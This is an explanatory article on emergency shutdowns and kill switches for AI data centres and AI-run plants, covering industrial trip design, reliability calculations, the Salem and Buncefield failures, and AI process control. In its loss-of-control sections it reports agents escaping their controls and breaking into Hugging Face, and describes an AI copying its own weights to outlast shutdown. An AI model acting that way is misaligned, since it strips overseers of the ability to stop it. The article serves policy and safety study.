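# Emergency shutdown and kill switches for AI data centres and AI-run industrial plants

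## What an emergency shutdown is and why it is proposed for AI

An emergency shutdown is a rapid, deliberate stop to a process that has become dangerous or is about to. Refineries, chemical plants and nuclear power stations all have equipment for this, and much of it acts automatically. Researchers had already proposed something similar for AI systems before American lawmakers introduced bills in 2026 to require it, usually under the name "kill switch". People use that name for any quick means of halting an AI system, from revoking a password to cutting the power to a building. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats kill switches and emergency shutdown systems as one family and notes that they are already standard in industrial safety.

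In industry, an emergency shutdown is usually narrower than that. It is a hard stop that hardware carries out whether or not the system being stopped cooperates.

### Control and protection

Every automated plant has a control system, a set of instruments and computers that reads temperatures, pressures and flows and adjusts valves and pumps to keep the process running. *Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says these systems are normally built to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents, and warns that accidents often result from their failure.

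A protective system, usually called a safety instrumented system in the process industries, stops a process when a measurement crosses a limit. Otherwise it leaves the process alone, and it does nothing to improve production. In a primer from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015), three engineers at the equipment maker Emerson write that the control system runs the plant for profit and the safety system interrupts it when necessary. They write that the two should have no components in common, though in real plants they sometimes do.

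HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes normal operating limits, within which the control system is meant to keep the process, from safe operating limits, which lie further out. The protective system acts at set points tied to the safe limits. Between the normal limits and these set points, the control system, or a person answering an alarm, has some room to correct the problem without a shutdown.

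A household hot-water cylinder has the same arrangement on a small scale. The Scottish Government's *Building Standards technical handbook 2017* (2017) gives guidance on sealed cylinders, which can explode if they malfunction and the water overheats. The control is a thermostat, which keeps the water at around 60ºC, hot enough to stop Legionella bacteria from developing. If the thermostat fails with the heat on, the water keeps warming until a separate thermal cut-out shuts off the heat. If the cut-out also fails, a relief valve on the vessel opens, normally at no more than 90ºC, and lets the hot water escape through a pipe. The water should never get above 100ºC. Under the guidance, each cylinder should have at least two independent safety devices, not counting the thermostat.

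The cut-out is a complete safety function, meaning one protective action from the detection of the danger to the end of it. It has the same three parts as a safety function in a refinery:

- The sensor measures something that shows the danger, here the temperature of the vessel.
- The logic compares the measurement with a limit and decides whether to act. In a cylinder this can be as crude as a strip of metal that bends when it gets hot enough. In a chemical plant it is usually a dedicated computer.
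- The final element does the stopping. Where a boiler heats the cylinder indirectly, the final element is a motorised valve that closes off the flow of heat from the boiler.

All three have to work. The valve will stay open if it is stuck or if nothing has detected the heat.

When the cut-out acts, this is called a trip, and the cut-out does not reset itself afterwards. The water stays cold until somebody comes to look, and that person may also find out why the thermostat failed. HSE likewise tells industry that a trip should not reset itself unless there is an adequate justification. An interlock, by contrast, prevents a dangerous action and releases by itself once the required condition is met. For example, a microwave oven will not start until its door is closed.

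Removing the heat is enough to make the cylinder safe, but HSE notes that some processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling or the injection of a chemical that inhibits the reaction, and this protection depends on supplies of power and water that may fail in the same accident. Before designing a shutdown, an engineer therefore has to define the safe state, in which the process can do no harm even if everyone walks away from it. Whether "off", the obvious candidate for AI, is a safe state depends on what the AI was doing at the time.

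### Two different things to stop

People discussing AI kill switches often confuse shutting down a factory or chemical plant that an AI controls with shutting down the AI itself and the computers it runs on.

When an AI controls a plant, the hazard is physical and on site. A reactor's pressure gauge gives the same reading whether a person, an ordinary controller or an AI opened the valve, so the protective system can work without any information about the AI. It needs a limit, its own sensor and its own valve, and the AI must not be able to interfere with it. Most of the existing engineering should carry over if these conditions are met.

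An industrial emergency shutdown can be triggered by a measurement such as water temperature, but there is no obvious equivalent when the AI is the thing to stop. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using software tools) might be breaking into a hospital's network while the building that houses it shows normal temperatures, normal power draw and no alarms. The harm happens somewhere else, through a network connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties the risk to the access that an AI system has, for example to the internet, to rented computing power or to other companies' software. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, who says that a factory has one big switch that shuts off all the machines, but that for AI the idea is "a little bit more of an aspiration than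 a reality".

The two cases can overlap, because the AI that controls a plant may run in a data centre hundreds of miles away. Shutting down that data centre also removes the plant's controller, so the plant then needs a working protective system of its own.

### Inside an AI data centre

A data centre is a building full of computers, together with the equipment that keeps them powered, cool and connected. In an AI data centre, accelerators do most of the work. These are chips built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs); Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these sites, also lists Google's and Amazon's own designs. Accelerators sit in servers, which sit in racks. According to the International Energy Agency's overview *Energy demand from AI*, servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average,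 while cooling uses from about 7% at the most efficient large sites to more than 30% at less efficient ones.

IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 a single data-centre rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak electricity demand of 65 households. It would give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers.

Cables and switches join the servers so that many accelerators can work on one calculation. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* describes how the company is joining hundreds of thousands of GPUs at its Fairwater site in Wisconsin into a single network that works as one supercomputer. An ordinary cloud data centre, by contrast, runs many small, unrelated jobs. A single AI job can also span several buildings. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that all support the training of one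 model. Other lines connect the building to the internet. Users reach the model through these lines, and the model acts on the outside world through them.

Data centres normally draw power from the grid, with batteries, known as an uninterruptible power supply, and generators as backup. The IEA notes that operators rarely use either but need both to meet their very high reliability requirements. Some American developers are also planning gas-fired power stations on site, because grid connections are slow to arrive. These other sources of power make it harder to stop a data centre by disconnecting it from the grid. Engineers design data centres to keep running when grid power fails, unlike chemical plants, which they make fail-safe so that a loss of power puts the plant into a safe state.

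Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment in November 2026. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's estimates rely largely on satellite images, permits and company statements, and it expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It also notes that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find, and that one large site may be running many jobs for many users, all of which stop if the site's power is cut.

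### Training, serving and copies

Developers use these machines to train AI models and to serve them. During training, the computers process enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust the model's internal numbers until its output is good. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks.

Training a leading model takes a vast installation, but running it takes far less. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper on cutting the power to an AI, concludes that a dangerous system could therefore run at more sites than could have produced it, and that these sites are smaller and less visible. This is consistent with the IEA's finding, quoted in the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*, that most of the energy used for AI now goes to inference, because each running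 copy uses a modest amount of energy but there are a great many of them.

A model can be copied because training produces only a set of numbers, called weights, which developers store as ordinary files. A company with many customers loads the same weights onto many groups of servers, often in several data centres, and spreads the requests among them. If one group fails, the others take over its work. This keeps the service running on an ordinary day, but it makes the model harder to shut down in an emergency. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says that strong AI systems run across many computers, so there is no single plug to pull.

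Anyone with a model's weights and enough computers can run a copy without the developer's agreement. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Thieves might steal weights that a developer keeps secret, and a sufficiently capable AI system might copy its own weights to other computers. In any of these cases, switching off the developer's servers would not stop the copies running elsewhere.

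"Stopping the AI" can therefore mean ending one agent's task, taking a model out of service everywhere its developer runs it, or making sure that no copy is running anywhere. Ending a task is routine, but nobody has shown how to make sure that no copy is running once a model's weights have spread.

### Loss of control

Some AI accidents do not require an emergency stop from outside. If a person uses an AI to commit fraud, the police can pursue that person, and if a system breaks down, its owner can switch it off. Colgan and colleagues set both cases aside because each has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. They focus on loss of control, using the definition in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), from the research institute RAND. It covers "situations where human oversight fails to adequately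 constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with consequences that are unintended and may be catastrophic.

Unlike the cut-out on a hot-water cylinder, which acts at a set temperature, the definition's phrase "adequately constrain" gives no measurable threshold. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. The definition also covers incidents of very different severity. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. A kill switch can help only in the first group, or if it is used early enough to keep an incident from passing into the second.

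Until 2026, these ideas were discussed mostly in research papers. In July of that year, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, as Hall reported, a researcher resigned from Anthropic over the risk to human survival, the company's chief executive called for slower progress, and its co-founder Jack Clark raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. Bills and an executive order on the subject appeared the same year.

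The proposals and objections, some of which predate these events, fall into four positions. The first is to cut the power to the building. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that an AI confined to data centres is technically relatively simple to shut down. The second is to build the off-switch into the chip, so that an accelerator will not work without authorisation wherever it is. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), for instance, proposes putting thousands of small security circuits in each accelerator. The third is to stop only the offending software and take away its passwords and network connections, because, as Feldgoise and colleagues caution, a broader shutdown may do more damage to bystanders. The fourth is not to rely on a kill switch, the position taken in the Center for Data Innovation's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue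 AI Problem* (2026).

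## How industrial plants build a hard stop

Cutting the power to a data centre would be a hard stop, and so would an off-switch built into a chip. Refineries and chemical plants have used hard stops for decades, and engineers have standard ways of building them and estimating how often they will fail. Official reports on two failures, at a nuclear power station in 1983 and a fuel depot in 2005, show how much worse hard stops can perform in practice than estimated.

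### A trip, step by step

This example of a steel vessel on a gas plant uses invented but typical figures. The control system holds the pressure at about 40 bar by adjusting a valve on the inlet pipe. If the valve sticks open, the pressure starts to rise. An alarm sounds in the control room at 45 bar, and the protective system trips if the pressure reaches 50. The vessel may burst somewhere above 60.

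Three transmitters used only by the protective system measure the pressure in the vessel. Each sends its reading as a current of 4 to 20 milliamps to a safety controller, which is a dedicated computer. The controller compares the three readings with the 50 bar limit several times a second and triggers the shutdown when at least two exceed it.

The controller stops the flow with a second valve on the inlet pipe, separate from the one that has stuck. A strong spring pushes this shutdown valve towards its closed position, and compressed air holds it open. The air passes through a small solenoid valve, which stays open only while the controller sends it a current. To trip the shutdown valve, the controller switches off the current. The solenoid valve lets the air escape, the spring closes the shutdown valve, and no more gas enters the vessel. The valve stays closed until an operator resets it.

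The whole shutdown sequence has to finish within the time the process allows. If the pressure takes 30 seconds to climb from 50 bar to 60, a valve that needs a minute to close gives no protection, however reliable it is.

In normal running the solenoid circuit is energised, and a trip cuts the current. Engineers call this "de-energise to trip", and it makes the system fail-safe. If a digger cuts the cable, a fuse blows or the air compressor breaks down, the spring closes the valve just as it would in an emergency. The transmitters work on the same principle. Their lowest valid signal is 4 milliamps, so the controller can distinguish a broken wire, which gives zero, from low pressure. If the controller had to send a current to close the valve, a cut wire would go unnoticed until the pressure rose and the valve failed to close.

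The drawback is that every loss of power or air stops the plant. Where an unwanted trip would itself be dangerous, designers choose the opposite arrangement. For example, a system that floods a room with gas to put out a fire usually needs power to act, so that a blown fuse doesn't release the gas while people are inside. Such a system must have a backup power supply and continuous monitoring of its wiring.

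Fail-safe design protects only against the loss of power, air or signal. If a valve has corroded in the open position, its spring cannot close it.

### Guards, keys and buttons

Factory machines usually endanger people through their moving parts, so much of the protective hardware keeps people away from those parts. The technical manual from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, describes the usual arrangement for industrial robots. A fence surrounds the robot, and an interlock on the gate or a curtain of light beams across the opening brings the robot to a safe state when somebody enters.

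A trapped-key interlock does the same job without electronics. The key sits in the machine's main power switch and comes out only when the switch is off. The same key opens the gate, and the gate's lock holds the key while the gate is open. Nobody can have the gate open while the power is on, unless somebody has made a spare key.

An electrical gate switch or stop button is usually wired to a safety relay. An ordinary relay is a switch operated by a small current. Its contacts can weld together, and the machine then keeps running after the gate opens. A safety relay has two sets of contacts in series, so the machine stops even if one set has welded. It also checks that both sets have opened before it allows a restart, so it detects a weld the next time the machine stops.

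ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard numbered ISO 13850, sets the rules for the red emergency-stop button. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must be available at all times and override every other function of the machine. The stop stays in force until somebody resets it by hand, and resetting it must not restart the machine. The button supplements guards and automatic protection but may not replace them, because it works only if a person notices the danger and reaches it.

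ISO 13850 also requires a design that lets a person decide to press the button without having to consider what will happen next. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a machine has no time for that, so the designer has to work out the consequences beforehand. On some machines, for instance, a magnet grips the workpiece, and cutting all the power would release it at full speed, so the emergency stop has to leave the magnet on. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

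Another standard, IEC 60204-1, sorts stops into three categories according to what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, from a manufacturer of robot arms, summarises them:

- A category 0 stop removes the power immediately, and the machine coasts or drops to a halt.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then removes the power.
- A category 2 stop brings the machine to rest under control and leaves the power on.

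A heavy spindle might keep turning for a minute after a category 0 stop, so a category 1 stop, which brakes it before cutting the power, can be safer. But the braking depends on the machine's own drive, which may be the part that has failed. *Stop Category*, from the sensor maker wenglor's glossary, describes category 1 as a time-delayed disconnection. A timer that the drive cannot influence would cut the power even if the drive failed to respond to the command to slow down.

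wenglor's glossary rules out category 2 for a shutdown in danger. OSHA describes a legitimate use for it in robots that share their space with people. The robot stands still with its power on while a worker is close, and resumes by itself when the worker has left. Sensors watch it throughout, and any movement sets off an immediate stop.

Some machines run only while they keep receiving a signal to continue. A technician who programs a live robot while standing next to it holds a dead-man's switch with three positions. The robot moves only while the switch is in the middle position, and no faster than 250 millimetres a second. It stops if the technician lets go or clenches the hand in fright. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies the same principle to remote-controlled mobile machines, which must stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a specified time. Some designs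 for off-switches in AI chips also use this principle.

### How reliable the stop has to be

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical and electronic protective systems. According to *What is IEC 61508?* by The 61508 Association, a British industry body, the standard covers design, installation, operation and maintenance, and defines four safety integrity levels, with SIL 4 for the highest risks. The current edition dates from 2010, and the association expects the next one in early 2027.

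IEC 61511 applies the same approach to refineries, chemical plants and similar sites. A company has to identify its hazards, specify a safety function for each hazard that needs one, show that the function is reliable enough, and then test it and control every change to it until the plant closes. The standard also calls for keeping the protective system separate from ordinary control. This precaution became more urgent after the Triton malware reached a plant's safety controllers in 2017.

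A SIL belongs to a complete safety function, from sensor to valve. For functions that have to act less than once a year, which IEC 61508 calls low-demand, it corresponds to a range for the average probability of failure on demand:

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | fails at most once in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | fails at most once in 100 demands |
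| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | fails at most once in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | fails at most once in 10,000 demands |

The hazard analysis determines which level a function needs. A team of engineers and operators goes through the plant pipe by pipe and asks what would happen if the pressure were higher than intended, or the flow lower or reversed. For each possible serious accident, they estimate how often it would happen with the existing safeguards and compare this with the frequency the company will accept.

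Suppose the control system on the gas vessel lets the pressure rise out of control once in ten years, and operators who hear the alarm fail to correct the problem one time in ten. Without a trip, the vessel would burst about once in 100 years. If the company accepts such an accident no more than once in 20,000 years, the trip may fail at most once in 200 demands, a probability of 0.005, which falls in SIL 2.

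The calculation multiplies the safeguards' chances of failing, so it is valid only if they fail independently. If the alarm used the same gauge as the control system, one stuck gauge would disable both. The operators would get no warning, and the company would have overestimated its protection.

### The probability of failure on demand

Some faults, such as a broken transmitter wire, are obvious at once, but the faults that matter most here are hidden. A shutdown valve that has seized open looks the same as a working valve that is open during normal operation, and only a test or a real emergency will reveal the difference.

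Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, derive the standard formula for a single channel, meaning one chain of equipment that can carry out the trip. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the chance that the channel has failed is close to zero. It then rises in almost a straight line and reaches about λT just before the next test. Since an emergency may come at any moment, the relevant figure is the average:

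PFD ≈ λT / 2

In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, the failure rate λ is 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and the component is tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The average probability of failure is then 0.0088, which is within SIL 2 but above the gas vessel's target of 0.005. The plant therefore runs with an undetected failed channel for an average of about 77 hours a year. They calculate that the component would pass around 56 yearly tests before one found a fault. One component's clean test record is therefore weak evidence of its reliability, and engineers need figures from many similar components.

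Engineers calculate a safety function's probability of failure by adding the probabilities of failure of its sensor, logic and final element. If the valve accounts for 0.0088, the transmitters and controller together can add only 0.0012 before the function drops to SIL 1.

A plant can improve on this by installing two channels, either of which can trip it. Engineers call this one-out-of-two, or 1oo2. If the channels failed independently, the average probability that both had failed would be (λT)²/3, or about 0.0001, which is 86 times lower than for a single channel. (Squaring the single-channel average of 0.0088 gives too low an answer, because the probability of failure peaks for both channels at the same time, just before a test.)

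Real channels are not independent. They often come from the same manufacturer, sit in the same weather and depend on the same technician, who may make the same mistake on both. The usual model assumes that a fraction of failures, β, disables both channels at once. These shared failures behave like the failures of one extra component that the whole trip depends on:

PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λT)² / 3 + βλT / 2

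With β at 5%, the first term is 0.00009 and the second, which covers shared causes, is 0.00044. The total is 0.00053, which is SIL 3 and about 17 times lower than for a single channel. Shared causes account for 83% of it. A third identical channel would lower the total only to about 0.00044, because it would not reduce the second term. Engineers gain more by making the channels different, for example by using instruments from two manufacturers and having different people test them on different days.

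The result then depends on β, which for a long time was based on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, measured it using some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggest 12% for shutdown valves and 15% for transmitters, compared with 5% and 6% in the industry's handbook. With a β of 12%, the pair of channels has a probability of failure of about 0.0011 and drops back to SIL 2. Some installations had no shared failures in certain kinds of equipment and others had a great many, so even a measured average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

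The formulas also assume a constant failure rate, which suits electronics better than mechanical parts, which wear, according to an article in the trade magazine Control Global. They leave out the time spent on repairs, though the 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives longer versions that include it. Repairs can matter a great deal if the plant keeps running during them. In one of Lundteigen and Rausand's examples, hidden faults give a pair of channels a probability of failure of about 0.00003. Disconnecting both channels for a month whenever one needs repair adds 0.0015, some 57 times as much.

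### Voting and false trips

A second channel that can trip the plant by itself can also trip it by mistake. If each channel gives a false signal once in ten years, a one-out-of-two system stops the plant needlessly about once every five years. A false trip interrupts production, and shutting down and restarting the plant create hazards. Operators may also be tempted to switch the protection off if false trips are frequent.

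Requiring both channels to agree (2oo2) almost eliminates false trips but makes the protection worse than a single channel, because a failure in either channel disables it. The gas vessel has three transmitters because two-out-of-three voting (2oo3) largely avoids this trade-off. A single failed transmitter can neither prevent a trip nor cause one. Technicians can also take one transmitter out of service for testing while the other two keep protecting the plant.

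The table compares the arrangements for the same λ, yearly tests and a β of 5%.

| Arrangement | Average probability of failure | Level | Effect of one false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | plant stops |
| Two channels, either can trip | 0.0005 | SIL 3 | plant stops |
| Two channels, both must agree | 0.017 | SIL 1 | none |
| Three channels, two must agree | 0.0007 | SIL 3 | none |

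Two-out-of-three voting is slightly less reliable than one-out-of-two, and shared causes still account for more than half of its probability of failure. Because voting is cheap for transmitters but expensive for large valves, many plants use three transmitters with one or two shutdown valves. The valves then account for most of the system's probability of failure.

### Salem, 1983

The Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey had a fail-safe trip with two channels. Electrical power held the reactor's control rods out of the core, and without it they would drop in and stop the chain reaction. Two circuit breakers stood in series on that supply, so opening either one would cut the power. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the automatic signal cut the current to the undervoltage coil in each breaker. The loss of current was supposed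 to release a latch and open the breaker.

On 22 February 1983, with the reactor at 20% power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protective system signalled both breakers to open, but neither did. An operator who had seen the level falling shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Because the reactor had shut down, the staff looked into why the operator had tripped it by hand and missed the failure of the automatic trip. They restarted the reactor, and on 25 February the same thing happened at 12% power. This time 25 seconds passed before the operators tripped it by hand.

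The manual trip worked because, as well as cutting the current to the undervoltage coil as the automatic signal did, it sent current to a second coil, the shunt coil. The fail-safe undervoltage mechanism had stuck, but the shunt coil opened the breaker by a separate mechanism that needed power.

In *Salem Restart Evaluation*, Dircks (1983) told the commissioners that the staff had found excessive wear on the latches in the undervoltage attachments. Poor lubrication and improper maintenance had sped up the wear, and dirt and more frequent use than the designers intended may have contributed. The station had done no preventive maintenance on the breakers since they were installed.

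At Salem's second reactor, one breaker had already failed a test in August 1982, and another had failed to open on a real signal in January 1983. Technicians then cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on the first reactor's breakers while a representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised. The work orders described the job as unrelated to safety equipment, so it received no quality-assurance review. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

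Both breakers had the same kind of latch and had been neglected in the same way, so this was a common-cause failure. In the standard model used in the NRC's analysis, one channel of the trip has a 0.0015 chance of failing, but the chance rises to 0.19 if the other channel has failed. The probability that both fail is therefore about 0.0003, more than 100 times higher than if the failures were independent. The analysts assumed a one-in-ten chance that the operators at Salem would not have tripped the reactor by hand, and they put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 220 for the two events together.

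The commission fined Salem's owners $850,000, its largest fine up to then, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*. NRC's *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), sent to every operator of a power reactor, called for preventive maintenance and regular testing of trip breakers, tests after every repair, and a review after every unscheduled shutdown to check whether the safety equipment had worked. At reactors with this kind of breaker, the automatic signal now had to operate the shunt coil too.

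The commission's task force had also proposed a separate shutdown system of a different design for Westinghouse reactors. According to notes of a meeting of NRC advisers, one of them, W. Kerr, asked how this fitted a problem that the task force itself had blamed on poor maintenance and management. A different mechanism does protect against a sticking latch, as the shunt coil had just demonstrated. But Kerr's question was reasonable, because a station that neglects one mechanism may well neglect the other.

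### Buncefield, 2005

Buncefield was a fuel depot north of London. The Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the official report by Britain's safety and environment regulators, describes how a petrol tank there overflowed even though it had two systems to prevent this. One was a gauge that showed the fuel level on a control-room screen and had three alarms set at increasing levels. The other was an independent switch, set above the highest alarm, that should have closed the incoming pipelines automatically.

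Tank 912 was filling on the night of 10 December 2005. At 3:05 in the morning its gauge stuck. The petrol kept rising, but all three alarms relied on the gauge, so none sounded. The supervisors normally relied on the alarms and had no reason to act. The petrol reached the switch, which did nothing, and at 5:37 it began to pour out of vents in the roof. The vapour formed a cloud about 360 metres across. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion and five-day fire injured more than 40 people. Nobody died, largely because it was early on a Sunday.

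The switch was about 17 months old. Unlike the tank's original switch, which the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, describes as non-checkable, it had a lever for testing. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and returning it to the horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever also had a lower position, because the same model could be used to detect a tank that was running empty. On Tank 912, that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor who installed the switch left it off, apparently thinking it was there to deter tampering. Without the padlock, the lever could stay in the lower position after a test or drop into it. The test lever therefore added a way to disable the switch that the original model did not have.

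The depot had plenty of evidence that its protection was unreliable. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, and the supervisors had got used to freeing it by raising it and letting it settle. One of them asked for a backup switch. In 2004 the depot had knowingly used Tank 912 for about three months while the previous switch was not working, and a neighbouring tank had gone without one for at least nine months. The control-room screen also had a red emergency "stop" button that had never been connected to anything, and several supervisors did not know this.

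The tank had fewer working protections than it appeared to have on paper. Its three alarms all relied on the same gauge, its automatic switch was disabled, and its emergency button was only a picture. The failure rate λ could not have revealed these faults, because it describes equipment that somebody has installed correctly and put back into service after each test. This is why IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 cover procedures, competence and record-keeping as well as probabilities.

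Five companies were convicted, and HSE's *Buncefield response* puts their combined fines and costs at almost £10 million. The companies that made and installed the switch were fined £1,000 each. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below the horizontal, so nobody needs to understand what the padlock does.

### Proof tests

A proof test is a search for hidden faults. In a full test of the gas vessel's trip, technicians feed a high-pressure signal into the transmitters and check that the shutdown valve closes. Testing only the transmitters and the controller would miss a failure like the one at Salem, where the protective system detected the danger and sent the right signal but the breakers failed to open. After the test, somebody has to confirm that the whole function is back in service, ideally a person who did not carry out the work.

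Testing twice as often halves λT/2, but only for the faults the test can find. *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, by the control-system maker Yokogawa, gives a formula for imperfect tests. Suppose the yearly test of the single channel finds 90% of hidden faults and the channel stays in service for 15 years. These detectable faults contribute 0.0079 to the average probability of failure. The remaining 10% accumulate for the full 15 years and contribute 0.0131. The total is 0.021, which puts the channel in SIL 1, although it had appeared to meet SIL 2.

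Fully closing the shutdown valve stops the plant, and many plants run for years between planned shutdowns. Operators therefore use partial-stroke tests, which close the valve by perhaps a tenth or a fifth of its travel and reopen it while the process keeps running. This can free a valve that has begun to stick or reveal one that has seized. If a monthly partial-stroke test found 60% of the hidden faults and a full yearly test found the rest, the single channel's probability of failure would fall from 0.0088 to 0.0039. That would meet the vessel's target of 0.005 without a second valve. A partial stroke cannot show that the valve will close all the way or hold back the gas once closed, so a full test is still needed at the next shutdown.

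## Stopping an industrial plant that is run by AI

An AI that runs a plant takes over work from the control system, the operators or both. The protective system can stay unchanged. The harm the AI could do before a trip stops it depends on whether it advises the operators, sets targets for ordinary controllers, or moves the valves itself.

### Three jobs for an AI in a plant

An adviser reads the plant's measurements and recommends settings, and the operators decide whether to use them. The German chemical company Evonik described an adviser called COMPAS in November 2026. Evonik's engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained AI models to reproduce the results almost instantly. Evonik uses COMPAS at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The first applications cut steam use per unit of product by about 6%.

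An AI that only advises operators cannot control the valves or the trip, and the operators can carry on without it if it breaks down. Its advice can still do harm if they follow it and it is wrong. The American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warn in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) that AI can give operators false information, and that people who rely on it may lose the skill to run a plant by hand.

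An AI might set the target temperature for a vessel while an ordinary controller moves the valves. Engineers program the controller to reject any target outside a fixed range. The AI can still choose a poor target within that range, but it has no access to the range setting, the valves or the trip.

Google's system for cooling its data centres works much like this. When it was introduced in 2016, it only recommended actions, but the operators found that carrying them out took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the automatic version. Every five minutes, an AI in the cloud takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how much energy different actions would use. It discards actions that it has low confidence in or that break the operators' safety rules, and sends the best of the rest to the data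 centre. A local control system checks these against its own limits before carrying them out. This check makes the system closer to target-setting, although Google calls it direct control.

The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below the historical level when Google launched automatic control, and about 30% below it nine months later. Google kept the AI within a narrow operating range and accepted smaller savings than it might otherwise have had.

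An AI directly controls valves at ENEOS Materials' chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which produces butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Conventional controllers had never managed one of the plant's distillation columns well, so operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and make the most of waste heat. Yokogawa, working with a Japanese university, had developed a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. It was trained on a simulator. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article produced with Yokogawa's support, operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. The engineers let it control the valves only after this review.

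In early 2022 the AI ran the column for 35 days without operators taking over. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the column used 40% less steam under AI control than under manual control, and that ENEOS had formally adopted the AI after almost a year of tests. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. Fixed rules limit what the AI can do, the plant's alarms and interlocks stay active, and the operators can switch the AI off.

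At first the operators were unsure about using that switch. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether it was all right to stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Operators will take longer to switch off an AI if they feel they need permission first.

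### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025) describes a more ambitious use of the same algorithm at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several AI agents together control the unit that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. The engineers introduced the agents in three phases and connected them through the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still apply. The first results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10–15% and electricity use by about 5%.

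According to MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026), Aramco now lets AI agents act autonomously in its core operations, within guardrails that include keeping a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" can mean that a person approves every action or only that a person is watching, and someone who is only watching may notice a problem too late.

Honeywell (2026) introduced its Experion Cognition system in June, after a live demonstration at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. The system's agents look for abnormal situations and either recommend a response or act on the operator's behalf. In several pilots, its predictions came an average of 5 to 10 minutes before the alarm. Honeywell did not describe the agents' safeguards in its announcement.

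This use of AI affects a different safeguard, the operators' response to alarms. On the gas vessel, that response counted as separate from the control system. Honeywell promotes its agents partly as a way for less experienced operators to run a plant. If those operators depend on the AI to understand what is going wrong, their response is no longer an independent safeguard.

All these results come from companies that sell or use the systems, and they mostly concern energy, product quality and workload. Even four trouble-free years on one column are weak evidence of how an AI will behave in a rare emergency.

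### An overfed reactor

This example uses invented figures. A reactor holds a liquid at 80°C. A second chemical, the feed, flows in and reacts with it, giving off heat. Every 25 kilograms of feed that reacts releases enough heat to warm the contents by 1°C. At the normal rate of 30 kilograms a minute, the temperature would rise by 1.2°C a minute without cooling. A water jacket around the vessel removes this heat and can offset a rise of up to 1.6°C a minute. Above 120°C the contents start to decompose, producing gas and more heat, which may burst the vessel.

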